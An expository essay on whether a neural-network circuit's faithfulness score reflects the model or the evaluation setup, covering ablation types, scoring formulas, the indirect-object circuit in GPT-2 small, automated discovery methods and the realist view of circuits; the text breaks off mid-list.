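# Is a scored circuit a property of the model or of the evaluation setup?

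## How a circuit is found in a neural network and scored

A circuit is a small part of a neural network's computation that researchers claim carries out a particular task, such as choosing a verb that agrees with its subject. The idea comes from mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computations produce its behaviour. To test a proposed circuit, researchers switch off the rest of the network and measure how much of the behaviour remains. They can do both steps in several ways, and the same circuit can score well under some and badly under others. Researchers therefore disagree about whether a good score establishes a fact about the network or only about the network under one particular test.

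### The network as a graph

Most circuit research concerns transformers, the architecture of most current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and holds a long list of numbers for each one. Researchers call these lists the residual stream. Attention heads and MLP blocks read from the stream and write to it. An attention head moves information between token positions. It gives a weight to the current position and each earlier one, takes a weighted mix of what those positions hold, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. Researchers say that a head "attends" to the positions with large weights. An MLP block, a small network of artificial neurons, works on one position at a time. At the end, the model converts the stream at the last position into a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit makes that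 token more likely to come next.

Heads and MLP blocks only ever add to the stream, so its content at any point is a sum:

stream = initial token values + outputs of all earlier heads + outputs of all earlier MLP blocks

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) bases its analysis on the fact that each unit's input contains one term for every earlier unit. A researcher can treat each term as a separate connection, which gives a computation graph with heads and MLP blocks as nodes and an edge from each node to every later one. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, is tiny by current standards, with 12 layers of 12 heads each, but its graph has 32,491 edges by the count in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024).

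A circuit is a subgraph of this graph. The definition doesn't specify how finely to divide the network, so a "component" is whatever unit a study picks. Many studies use whole heads and MLP blocks. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) used single neurons and found that about 200 of them nearly accounted for subject–verb agreement in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

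### The indirect object circuit

The standard worked example is *Interpretability in the Wild*, in which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). They generated prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Their metric was the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Across 100,000 prompts, the logit difference averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

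Finding the parts responsible requires both clean and corrupted prompts. A clean prompt is one on which the model does the task. A corrupted prompt is a near copy, altered so that the right answer changes. For subject–verb agreement, "The keys on the cabinet" becomes "The key on the cabinet". For IOI, Wang and colleagues filled the same templates with three unrelated names, so no name occurs twice and no answer is right.

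They searched backwards from the output. One head at a time, they ran the model on a clean prompt but replaced the head's direct contribution to the logits with its value on the corrupted prompt. Only a few heads in the last layers made much difference. They then looked for the earlier heads that fed those few, and repeated the procedure until they reached the start of the sentence.

Wang and colleagues found three main classes of head, which together match a simple algorithm: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Duplicate token heads act at the second "John". They attend back to the first "John" and write a signal that the name has already appeared and where. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) carry that signal to the last position, where it turns the attention of the name mover heads away from "John". These heads attend to "Mary" instead and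 copy the name to the output. Wang and colleagues also tested the copying without switching anything off. When they fed names directly through the weights of the three name movers, the same name was among the top five output tokens over 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head.

The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. Two of the minor classes detect the repeated name by another route. Negative name movers make the right answer less likely, and Wang and colleagues could only guess why. The oddest class, the backup name movers, copies the name only if the regular name movers are off. Wang and colleagues discovered them by switching off all the name movers at once. They expected the behaviour to collapse, but the logit difference fell by just 5%.

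With the heads outside the circuit switched off, the average logit difference was 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, which gives the often-cited figure of 87%. That figure shifted considerably when other researchers changed details of the test. It also covers only attention heads. Wang and colleagues left every MLP block running, and the model could not do the task at all without the MLP blocks after the first layer.

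### Ways to switch a part off

Switching off a component or connection is called ablation, and it means replacing its activation (the numbers it outputs on a given input) with another value. Three replacement values are common.

Zero ablation, the simplest choice, sets a component's activation to zero. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy and objected that zero is arbitrary, since later components may rely on the usual average as a constant offset. Mean ablation replaces the activation with its average over a chosen set of inputs, which removes only the information that varies across the set. In the IOI experiments, the averages came from the three-name prompts, so a head's output could still indicate that a name was due, but not which name. Resample ablation, which many authors call activation patching, substitutes the component's activation on a different input, usually the corrupted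 partner of the clean prompt. Its advantage is that the component only takes values it would really produce.

A researcher also has to decide what to replace. Node ablation changes a component's output for every later component that reads it. Edge ablation changes it for one reader only. Hanna and colleagues write the edge version as a rule for the input to each node v:

input to v = sum over earlier nodes u of (u's output in the current run if the edge from u to v is in the circuit, and u's output on the corrupted prompt if it is not)

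Running a circuit that contains every edge is the same as running the ordinary model on the clean prompt, and running one that contains no edges is the same as running the model on the corrupted prompt.

Researchers also make other choices, such as whether to ablate at all token positions or only some. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six decisions that go into an ablation method. It compares seven well-known studies, no two of which match on all six.

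### Faithfulness

Faithfulness is how much of the full model's behaviour, by a stated metric, remains when everything outside the circuit is ablated. Two formulas are in use. Write m(M) for the full model's average score on the metric and m(C) for the score with only the circuit C intact. The plain ratio is

m(C) / m(M)

and for the IOI circuit it gives 3.10 / 3.56, or 87%. The normalised form is

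(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where ∅ is the empty circuit, the model with every component ablated. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, chose this version because it gives both ends of the scale a meaning. At 0 the circuit recovers nothing beyond what is left with everything off, and at 1 it matches the full model.

The formulas agree when the empty circuit scores zero, but otherwise they can differ a lot. Suppose the ablation is resampling and the corrupted prompt swaps the two names' roles, so that a model with a logit difference of +3.56 on the clean prompt has −3.56 on the corrupted one. A circuit with a logit difference of 0, which favours neither name, then scores 0 on the plain ratio and 0.5 on the normalised one. A circuit with a logit difference of 3.10 scores 0.87 and 0.94.

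Neither number has to lie between 0 and 1. A network contains components that push the output away from the right answer, like the negative name movers, and a circuit that omits them can produce a larger logit difference than the whole model does. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a faithfulness of 3.48 for one circuit. The plain ratio is negative when the full model gives the right answer a higher logit than the wrong one but the circuit alone does the reverse. The normalised form is negative when the circuit does worse than no circuit at all.

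Whether 1.2 is a better score than 1 depends on the researcher's aim. Mueller and colleagues noticed that the literature had been using one word both for finding the components that help with a task and for finding all the components that affect it, including the harmful ones. They split the measure in two. A higher score is better for the first aim, while any distance from 1 counts as error for the second.

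The score a circuit must reach is also a convention. Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits that recover at least 85% of the model's performance with 1–2% of its edges. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026), on refusal and flattery in language models, uses the same 85% threshold. *The Validation Gap* (2025), a study of arithmetic, adds edges until the score is between 99% and 101%.

### Completeness and minimality

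A faithful circuit can still omit half of the components that compute the answer. Wang and colleagues give a toy case in which a model runs two identical circuits in parallel, and either is enough for the right answer. Keeping one and ablating the other gives perfect faithfulness. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) makes the general point that faithfulness measures how much performance a circuit can support, while the intact model may depend on that circuit very little.

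Completeness is meant to catch this. The usual check runs the experiment the other way round, ablating the circuit and leaving everything else on. If the behaviour disappears, nothing important was outside. Arora and colleagues compute the score with the normalised formula, putting the rest of the network in place of C, so a perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. (The name is unfortunate, since lower is better.)

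Wang and colleagues originally asked for more. For every subset K of the circuit, removing K from the circuit and removing K from the full model should leave similar scores:

|m(C without K) − m(M without K)| should be small for every K

The researchers who found the IOI circuit could not check every subset of its 26 heads, so they sampled. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small gaps, but a search for bad subsets found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's entire logit difference. The circuit therefore fails their hardest test, as they acknowledged. Some kind of failure seems to be normal. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), reports that circuits are rarely small, sufficient and necessary all at once.

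A circuit is minimal if every part of it is needed for its score. Removing one head at a time can miss a needed head, because a backup head may compensate for the loss. Wang and colleagues therefore required only that removing each component noticeably change the score after some set of other components had already been removed. All 26 heads passed, though for some the change was only about 1% of the original logit difference.

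This definition can count superfluous nodes as necessary. In a LessWrong post examining the criteria, the researchers Niels and Iván describe a circuit with two superfluous nodes, one that always outputs −1 and one that always outputs +1. Both count as necessary because removing either one ruins the result, even though removing both changes nothing. Rather than judging parts one by one, Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness at many circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, which rewards methods that reach a good score with few edges.

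### Automated search

Finding the IOI circuit took a lot of manual work. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) divided the usual procedure into three steps: choose a behaviour, a dataset and a metric; choose the units; and ablate repeatedly to remove what does not matter. It then automated the third step. Researchers now do most of this work with three families of methods.

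- **ACDC**, the algorithm of Conmy and colleagues, works back from the output and deletes each edge whose ablation raises the KL divergence, a measure of how far the output probabilities have moved from the full model's, by less than a set threshold.
- **EAP-IG**, from Hanna and colleagues, estimates the effect of ablating each edge from gradients at several points between the corrupted and the clean input, then builds the circuit from the edges with the largest estimated effects.
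- **Mask optimisation** gives every edge an adjustable number between 0 (ablated) and 1 (kept) and trains these numbers to preserve the model's output with as few edges as possible.

In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) used a mask of this kind on a model with 13 billion parameters, about 100 times the size of GPT-2 small. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) applies such a mask to nodes instead of edges.

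Researchers have not settled which method is best. EAP-IG did best on average in tests by Mueller and colleagues, but they did not test ACDC. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) favors ACDC because, in models above 160 million parameters, ACDC circuits recovered 79–99% of the model's accuracy, while EAP-IG circuits of the same size recovered only 2–15%. One possible reason is that picking edges by their individual scores can produce a disconnected circuit.

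All of these methods need inputs, an ablation and a metric to find a circuit, so those choices influence which circuit is found as well as its score. Mueller and colleagues tested circuits with resample ablation, and circuits found with resample ablation scored better than those found with mean ablation. They had expected this because searching with resample ablation more closely resembled the test.

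### What the score depends on

A faithfulness score is therefore a function of five things:

score = f(M, C, D, a, m)

M is the model, C the circuit, D the inputs (clean prompts and the source of the replacement values), a the ablation and m the metric. C includes the choice of units. A threshold on the score determines whether the circuit passes.

A sentence such as "26 heads in GPT-2 small identify the indirect object" mentions a model, a circuit and a task. It omits the three-name prompts, averages and logit differences that the 87% score depends on. The claim may be about the model and the circuit alone, with D, a and m used only to measure how well it holds. Or it may have no definite meaning until someone specifies D, a and m.

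## How far a score moves when only the test changes

A toy model with three components is enough to show how the choice of test changes a score. Suppose the model chooses between "is" and "are" after phrases like "The key on the cabinet". Its margin for the right answer, "is", is the logit of "is" minus the logit of "are", and the margin is a sum:

margin = u + v + k

The components u and v each detect whether the subject is singular. Both output 2 on the scored prompts, where the subject is singular, and −2 on the corrupted prompts, where it is plural. The third component, k, has a fixed preference for "is" and outputs 1 on every prompt. The full model's margin is therefore 5 on the scored prompts and −3 on the corrupted ones.

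We now keep u and ablate v and k. Zero ablation sets both to 0, which leaves a margin of 2. Mean ablation over a set that is half singular and half plural sets v to its average of 0 but leaves k at 1 because k never varies, so the margin is 3. Resample ablation takes both values from a corrupted prompt, where v is −2 and k is 1, so the margin is 1.

| Components left on | Zero ablation | Mean ablation | Resample ablation |
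|---|---|---|---|
| u, v and k | 5 (100%) | 5 (100%) | 5 (100%) |
| u and v | 4 (80%) | 5 (100%) | 5 (100%) |
| u | 2 (40%) | 3 (60%) | 1 (20%) |
| none | 0 | 1 | −3 |

The same component in the same model has a faithfulness of 40% under zero ablation, and 60% and 20% under the other two ablations. The normalised formula, which subtracts the empty circuit's margin, gives 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5. This removes most of the disagreement, and the remaining difference comes from k. Keeping u and v together gives 80% under zero ablation and 100% under the other two, so k belongs in the circuit only under zero ablation. With a pass threshold of 85%, a circuit of u and v fails under zero ablation and passes under the other two. Both results are correct, because k raises the margin for "is" but carries no information about the subject.

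The score also depends on the metric. With accuracy as the metric, any positive margin counts as a right answer, so u alone and v alone each score 100% under all three ablations, even though the two circuits share no components. Under mean ablation, even the empty circuit gets every scored prompt right, because of k.

### The indirect object circuit under other tests

Something similar happens with real circuits. In 2024, Miller and colleagues retested the IOI circuit, which Wang and colleagues had scored at 87%. Their six design choices are:

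- how finely to divide the network
- whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths from input to output
- what value to insert
- at which token positions to insert it
- whether to remove the signal from a clean run or restore it to a corrupted one
- whether to do this to the circuit or to everything outside it

Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating heads. Ablating the heads outside a circuit leaves every connection between two circuit heads working, including connections that the circuit doesn't contain. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead, at the token positions that the circuit specifies, the median score rose to well over 100%, which means the circuit far exceeded the model instead of reproducing what it does. This bothered them because this version of the test best matches the original hypothesis.

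Other changes moved the score too. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, although the difference was statistically significant for heads but not for connections. Ablating at every token position, rather than only at positions outside the circuit's specification, also lowered the score, as did computing the mean from fewer three-name prompts. (Wang and colleagues had used about seven per template.) The circuit did better when the repeated name comes first in the prompt, as in "When John and Mary went to the store, John", than when it comes second.

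The score even depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the division. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts and then divided the circuit's average by the full model's. Miller and colleagues also tried dividing prompt by prompt and then averaging the percentages, which gave substantially higher scores. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 0.5. Dividing the averages gives 85%, while averaging the two ratios, 75% and 500%, gives 288%.

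Scores varied widely from prompt to prompt under any one test, with the middle half spanning up to 50 percentage points and a few reaching tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues concluded that the circuit is faithful on average but not on many single prompts, and that an average near 100% may partly come from very high and very low scores cancelling out.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) argue in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that this spread is mostly harmless. They looked at single prompts for IOI and two other tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. On one subject–verb agreement prompt, a circuit of 31 edges scored within 0.27 of the ideal value of 1, while a larger circuit scored about 80 away from it. Such extreme scores usually occurred where the full model's response was close to zero, which made the denominator of the formula close to zero. The raw gap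 between circuit and model tended to be smaller on those prompts than on others. This explains the scores in the thousands of percent well. It is less convincing for the spread in the middle half of the IOI prompts, since the model's average logit difference there is 3.56 and near-ties should be fairly rare.

Miller and colleagues found the same sensitivity in two other published circuits. One recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. When every component is mean-ablated, the model is right about a third of the time, as expected by chance. When every component is resampled, it is never right, because the corrupted prompt always names an athlete from a different sport and the inserted activations favour that sport. The circuit also scored 0% under resample ablation, and far more under mean ablation. The original study was only meant to locate where the model recalls the fact, so this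 result doesn't refute it. But "switching off" is a loose description of resampling, which also pushes the model towards a particular wrong answer, as it did in the toy model that scored −3.

Miller and colleagues concluded from these results, and from tiny models compiled from known programs, that the ablation partly determines what task the circuit has to perform.

### Zeros against borrowed values

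More recent work has found larger gaps in newer models. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) gave Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model from Alibaba, ten two-option questions about capital cities and picked the 12 neurons that hurt the right answer most when zeroed. Zeroing all 12 cut the right answer's margin by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons did almost nothing. The effect carried over to rephrased questions, and on ten new questions the cut was 24%. By the usual standards, this is good evidence that the neurons matter for the task.

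Yavuz then replaced the same neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions, and the margin moved by 1% at most. Mean ablation had no effect either. Both replacements made little difference because the activations hardly vary. A neuron's typical deviation from its average on the other questions was 0.12, against a typical magnitude of 2.53. The model needs these neurons to output roughly their usual values, but Yavuz found no sign that they carry information about Paris or Stockholm. Whether they are "part of the circuit for capitals" depends on whether the circuit should include things the answer needs or only things that distinguish one answer from another. Zeroing and replacement don't always differ this much in their effects. In a second experiment, on questions that take two steps of recall, Yavuz selected neurons by zeroing them, and replacing their values with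 those from other questions did about as much damage as zeroing.

Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, compared the two kinds of test across several models. Their software library, CircuitKIT, runs different discovery methods and tests on a common format. They used EAP-IG to find circuits for two tasks in six models, keeping about 70% of the components each time, and scored every circuit twice. The patching score comes from resample ablation and the ablation score from zero ablation. Both use a scale on which the corrupted run is 0 and the full model is 1. The IOI results were:

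| Model | Patching score | Ablation score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.91 | 0.54 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Phi-2 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The six circuits look about equally good on patching scores alone, but on ablation scores alone, discovery appears to have worked in Phi-2 and failed in Gemma.

Changing the test can also change how discovery methods rank. On IOI in GPT-2 small, a variant of EAP-IG called EAP-GP tied for first of six methods by patching score (1.00) but came fifth by ablation score (0.22). A method called CD-T came fourth by patching (0.89) and first by ablation (1.00). These results show that the choice of ablation can reverse a ranking of methods. Seth and colleagues credit Miller and colleagues with showing this, but the 2024 experiments didn't show it.

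The widest gap came from a circuit for refusing harmful requests in the chat version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, which scored 0.85 under patching and −2.61 under ablation. When the rest of the network was set to zero, the circuit's measured tendency to refuse harmful requests was lower than the full model's tendency to refuse harmless ones.

It is unclear which score to trust. Seth and colleagues used ten importance rankings to decide which parts of a Llama model to delete, and the rankings with higher patching scores tended to preserve less accuracy (a rank correlation of −0.78, for one model and one task). When they instead used the rankings to choose which parts to store at lower numerical precision, only the ablation score predicted how much accuracy survived.

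Smaller circuits seem more sensitive to a change of ablation method, but size can't be the whole explanation. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports circuits found with resample ablation for completing the documentation of Python functions. Under mean ablation, one with 64 edges in Gemma-3-1B and one with 512 edges in Llama-3.2-3B both scored 0.00, while one with 512 edges in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92. The circuits that still scored well after a change of ablation method generally contained most of the graph, which suggests that sensitivity grows with the share of edges ablated. But the CircuitKIT circuits kept about 70% of the components, and their scores still fell as low as 0.24.

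A test can also be too easy. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* reports that, in early experiments, resample ablation gave good scores much more readily than mean ablation did, but the resulting circuits were unsatisfying on inspection. The final work used mean ablation, partly because it produced more complete circuits.

Some findings hold when the type of ablation changes. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tests a method that ranks heads to find the backup heads in the IOI circuit. Its rankings scored between 0.94 and 0.97 under zero, mean and resample ablation and under random noise, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ranking heads by ablating them one at a time scored between 0.60 and 0.75.

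Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied six tasks in five models and found that ablating another task's circuit usually hurt performance on a task about as much as ablating the task's own circuit, at least when the units were whole heads and MLP blocks. This finding held under both zero and mean ablation, but the circuits themselves were less stable. Two discovery methods produced circuits for the same task that shared only 23% of their combined components, while one method's circuits for two different tasks shared 56%.

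### Moving the pass threshold

Researchers often compare circuits by size, meaning the number of edges needed to reach a chosen faithfulness. Which of two models has the smaller circuit can depend on that target. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, trained two versions of GPT-2 small further on the same text, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training, which adds small, error-causing disturbances to the model's inputs so that it learns to resist them. Both versions answered more than 99% of IOI prompts correctly. Elimadi then used EAP-IG to build circuits of increasing size for each version and recorded the first size that reached each faithfulness target.

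| Faithfulness target | Edges, standard model | Edges, robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

At 70% the standard model has the smaller circuit, but at 95% its circuit is eight times as large as the robust model's. Elimadi doesn't regard anything below 85% as a circuit, and the standard model's advantage at 70% is also poorly supported. It disappeared in the comparison with one of the other robust models and reversed in a second pair trained on different text. The robust model's advantage at 90% and 95% is much better supported, since it held for all four robust models that met Elimadi's criteria and for the second pair.

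The size differences in the table look less dramatic next to the scores behind them. At 1,000 edges, the standard model's circuit scored 0.87 and the robust model's scored 0.91, so only the robust model's circuit met a 90% target. The standard model's score then rises so slowly that its circuit needs 4,000 edges to reach 90%. Scores also sometimes fall as edges are added. The robust model's circuit scored 0.97 with 2,000 edges but 0.92 with 4,000, so it passes a 95% threshold at 2,000 edges, fails at 4,000, and passes again at 8,000. A reported size of 2,000 edges therefore means only that 2,000 was the first size tried that passed.

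### Three diagnoses

In the largest measurement of this instability, *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) ran 15,840 setups on IOI in GPT-2 small. The setups combined different discovery objectives, ablations, sources of corrupted values, metrics, thresholds, prompt variants and random seeds, all taken from published software. Just under half of the setups yielded a circuit, and the median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their combined edges. Mahale also turned each circuit into a standard statement of which layers produce the behaviour and how many components are involved, and these statements differed in 73% of pairs. The most common statement placed the behaviour in the early layers, and the second most common placed it in the late layers.

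Much of this comes from circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, statements about which layers do the computation differed in 27% of pairs, versus 38% for random circuits of the same size. The discovered circuits are more consistent than chance, but not by a wide margin.

There are three quite different explanations for results like these, and they call for different remedies.

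**Measurement error.** There may be a definite circuit that each study estimates imperfectly. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, set this out formally. The true importance of a component e is its average effect over all the inputs that count as the task:

importance of e = average of S(e, x, x′) over pairs (x, x′) drawn from D

Here S is the change in the metric when e takes its activation from the corrupted input x′ instead of the clean input x, and D is the distribution of pairs (x, x′). A study estimates the average from a sample of pairs and then applies a cutoff, so a small error in the average can determine whether an edge is included. Méloux and colleagues computed the exact effects for IOI in GPT-2 small, without gradient approximation, and the effects still varied a lot between inputs.

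If this is the problem, more data and better estimators should help, and to some extent they do. Wu and colleagues changed the formula EAP-IG uses to score edges and ran both versions on separate samples of 1,000 prompts. The new version's circuits overlapped from sample to sample at least as much as the old version's, and often more. But in Mahale's data, fixing the random seed, which determines the prompts sampled, lowered the 73% by less than a tenth of a percentage point. More data also doesn't help when the prompts differ in kind. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-2 small's agreement circuits fall into two groups according to the sentence template, with almost no overlap between the groups, so a circuit from one template may fail on another.

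Two tests may each give a stable score and still disagree because they measure different things. This happens in the toy model, where k is in the circuit under zero ablation but not under the other ablations. It also fits Yavuz's neurons and the sports circuit, where one can predict which way the score will move and explain why. More data would not make the tests agree. The formula above depends on x′, so corrupting prompts differently changes the quantity being estimated rather than making the estimate worse. The remedy is to state the question precisely and choose the test to match.

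Some of the disagreement Mahale reports is of this kind. Using a single metric lowered the 73% to 59%, the largest reduction from fixing any one of the seven choices. Using a single ablation lowered it only to 70%, even though the ablation and the source of the corrupted values together accounted for most of the variation in circuit size. But fixing one choice leaves the other six free to vary, so we can't tell from these figures how much disagreement would remain with the question fully specified.

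There may be no definite circuit to measure, because different circuits may pass the same test equally well, with nothing in the network to make one of them the circuit. In that case, neither more data nor a more precise question would settle the matter. Mahale's evidence is that pairs of circuits agreed on which prompts they got right scarcely more often than chance would predict. If they were all versions of one mechanism, they should succeed and fail together. However, about a third of the circuits had only 10 edges, and the least accurate group picked the right name 51% of the time, which is no better than chance. Low agreement is expected between circuits that barely work. Agreement beyond chance was also very low among the larger and more accurate circuits, which is harder to dismiss, but those circuits still came from different setups.

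A researcher who wants to tell this diagnosis from a changed question has to hold the entire setup fixed and look for different circuits that all pass. In the toy model, the outcome depends on the metric. u and v are separate circuits with perfect scores when the metric is accuracy. When the metric is margin, under resample ablation, the smallest circuit that scores 100% is unique and consists of u and v together.

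## The view that a circuit is part of the model and the score measures it imperfectly

Realists about circuits believe that a network produces each behaviour in some definite way, whether or not anyone has worked it out. On their view, a circuit is the part of the network that produces the behaviour, and a faithfulness score is a fallible measurement of whether researchers have found that part. When estimates of a star's mass conflict, astronomers look for a fault in their methods and don't conclude that the star has no mass. Realists would treat conflicting scores for the IOI circuit the same way.

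Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, defend this position. They argue that a network generalises to new inputs by learning regularities in its training data, and that the resulting internal structure is the reason for its outputs. They call the ideal description of that structure the network's "ur-explanation" and argue that there is only one. If so, an explanation can be wrong even if it predicts every output correctly.

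### Exact facts about fixed weights

A trained network doesn't change while researchers study it, and anyone who runs the same intervention on the same input gets the same numbers. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, contrast this with weather, brains and economies. Researchers can measure and change every variable in a network exactly, so they can hold claims about its structure to an unusually strict standard. The different scores in the toy model of "is" and "are" don't contradict one another, because each is a fact about the same three components.

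This is correct, but it supports the realist view less than it seems to. Every fully specified intervention yields a fact about the weights, even one that keeps 26 heads chosen at random. Such facts don't determine which subgraph is the circuit. In the toy model, two researchers can know everything about u, v and k and still disagree about whether k belongs in the circuit.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that the best explanation depends on the researcher's concepts and purposes. They endorse a saying among interpretability researchers that a network can only be interpreted at a given scale of precision, and add that someone must also choose the metric that defines precision. A realist can accept all of this and still hold that, once a researcher has chosen a level of detail, the network determines which descriptions at that level are true.

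### Behaviour as evidence of a mechanism

Most circuit studies check whether the output survives ablation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this behavioural faithfulness and distinguish it from explanatory faithfulness, the degree to which the intermediate activations an explanation predicts, layer by layer, match the model's own. Two programs can return the same answers by different steps, so preserved behaviour is fallible evidence that researchers have found the mechanism. In the toy model, u alone scores 100% when the metric is accuracy, and a realist would say that the test failed to detect v.

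*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a test on a small model whose Boolean logic the researchers knew. Researchers trace circuits with cross-layer transcoders, which substitute for a network's MLP blocks and are trained to reproduce their outputs using only a few active features at a time. In the test, transcoders matched the model's behaviour but replaced chains of several steps with sums of one-step computations. A realist would say this can happen, since on that view an explanation can predict the outputs and still be false.

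However, the researchers could recognise the error only because they knew the mechanism in advance, and nobody has that knowledge for a language model. Each further check on a circuit is another intervention, with its own inputs, replacement values and metric. Even explanatory faithfulness, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi define it, holds over a stated distribution of inputs. If a mechanism can be defined only by listing tests, it is unclear what the tests are evidence for, so the realist needs a definition that doesn't mention a score.

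### What it is to implement an algorithm

The usual candidate is causal abstraction. A network implements an algorithm, on this account, if its parts can be matched to the algorithm's variables so that corresponding interventions have corresponding effects. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate it with an algorithm that takes four binary inputs and makes three comparisons:

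B1 = 1 if A1 = A2, otherwise 0

B2 = 1 if A3 = A4, otherwise 0

C = 1 if B1 = B2, otherwise 0

Their network has four inputs, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. The first two hidden units compute A1 − A2 and A2 − A1, with negative results set to zero, so they are equal exactly when the two inputs are equal. The next two units do the same for A3 and A4. The alignment matches B1 to the first pair of units and B2 to the second pair, and reads each variable as 1 if its two units are equal. It matches C to the output, which it reads as 1 if the output is zero or less. The second hidden layer has no counterpart in the algorithm. The requirement, for every intervention i on the matched parts, is:

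translation of (network run under i) = algorithm run under (translation of i)

Suppose the base input is 1, 1, 0, 0. Both pairs match, so C is 1. On the donor input 1, 0, 0, 0, the first pair doesn't match. We run the network on the base input but give the first two hidden units their donor values, 1 and 0. In the algorithm, this corresponds to setting B1 to 0 while B2 stays at 1, so C should become 0. The network's output does rise above zero, which translates to 0. This is an interchange intervention. Resample ablation performs the same kind of swap to remove information, while an interchange intervention also tests a prediction of the new answer.

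Large networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly. The standard measure of the match is interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that an algorithm scoring below 100% describes the network only approximately. *Causal Abstraction* treats circuit ablation as a special case, in which the algorithm has just three variables. A faithfulness score is then a weak test of a relation between network and algorithm that is defined independently of the score.

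That relation still depends on the alignment. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) calls an algorithm a faithful interpretation of a network only relative to a particular alignment. Philosophers met a similar problem decades ago, when critics argued that a loose enough mapping between physical and computational states would make almost any object implement almost any computation. Requiring interventions to match rules out many of these mappings, but some puzzling ones remain. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a second system in which one variable computes the complete four-input answer and the output copies it. Recoding its variables one-to-one turns it into the algorithm above. A realist therefore has to say which alignments are legitimate, since a flexible enough one may fit an algorithm that the network doesn't use.

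### Agreement between methods

Realists also argue that if methods with different assumptions identify the same components, the simplest explanation is that those components produce the behavior being studied. The strength of this argument depends on how different the methods really are.

An early case is *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024), in which Ge, Zhu and colleagues studied IOI in GPT-2 small with sparse autoencoders. These networks are trained to rewrite an activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, in this case 24,576 features for each autoencoder. They also replaced the MLP blocks with transcoders and held the attention weights fixed, which let them trace the right answer's logit back through the features without ablating components and rerunning the model. The features they found ran through four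 of the classes of head that Wang and colleagues had described in 2022, including the name movers and the S-inhibition heads. Because the tracing involved no ablation, a shared choice of replacement value can't explain this agreement, and backup heads had no missing parts to compensate for.

The agreement didn't extend to the features, though. Ge and colleagues compared "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" with a version that swaps the first two names. The important heads were the same, but the features were completely different. In the first prompt, the model finds "Mary" through a feature for a name that follows "and". In the second, "Mary" comes before "and", and the model relies on a feature for the likely main topic of the text. Whether GPT-2 small has one IOI circuit or two therefore depends on whether the circuit is described in heads or in features. The realist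 can reply that both descriptions are true, because the same heads carry different signals. This may help explain why Miller and colleagues got higher scores with one name order than with the other. But Ge and colleagues examined only these two prompts in detail, called their interpretation non-rigorous, and knew the published circuit when they labelled the features.

A more systematic case comes from biology. Protein language models predict hidden amino acids in a protein's sequence, and they do it well when a segment of the protein occurs twice, because they can copy from the other occurrence. Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Meets Biology*, looked for the circuit that does this in a model called ESM-3. They corrupted the other copy in four ways:

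- replacing every amino acid with a biochemically similar one
- replacing half of them with very dissimilar ones
- shuffling their order
- masking them all

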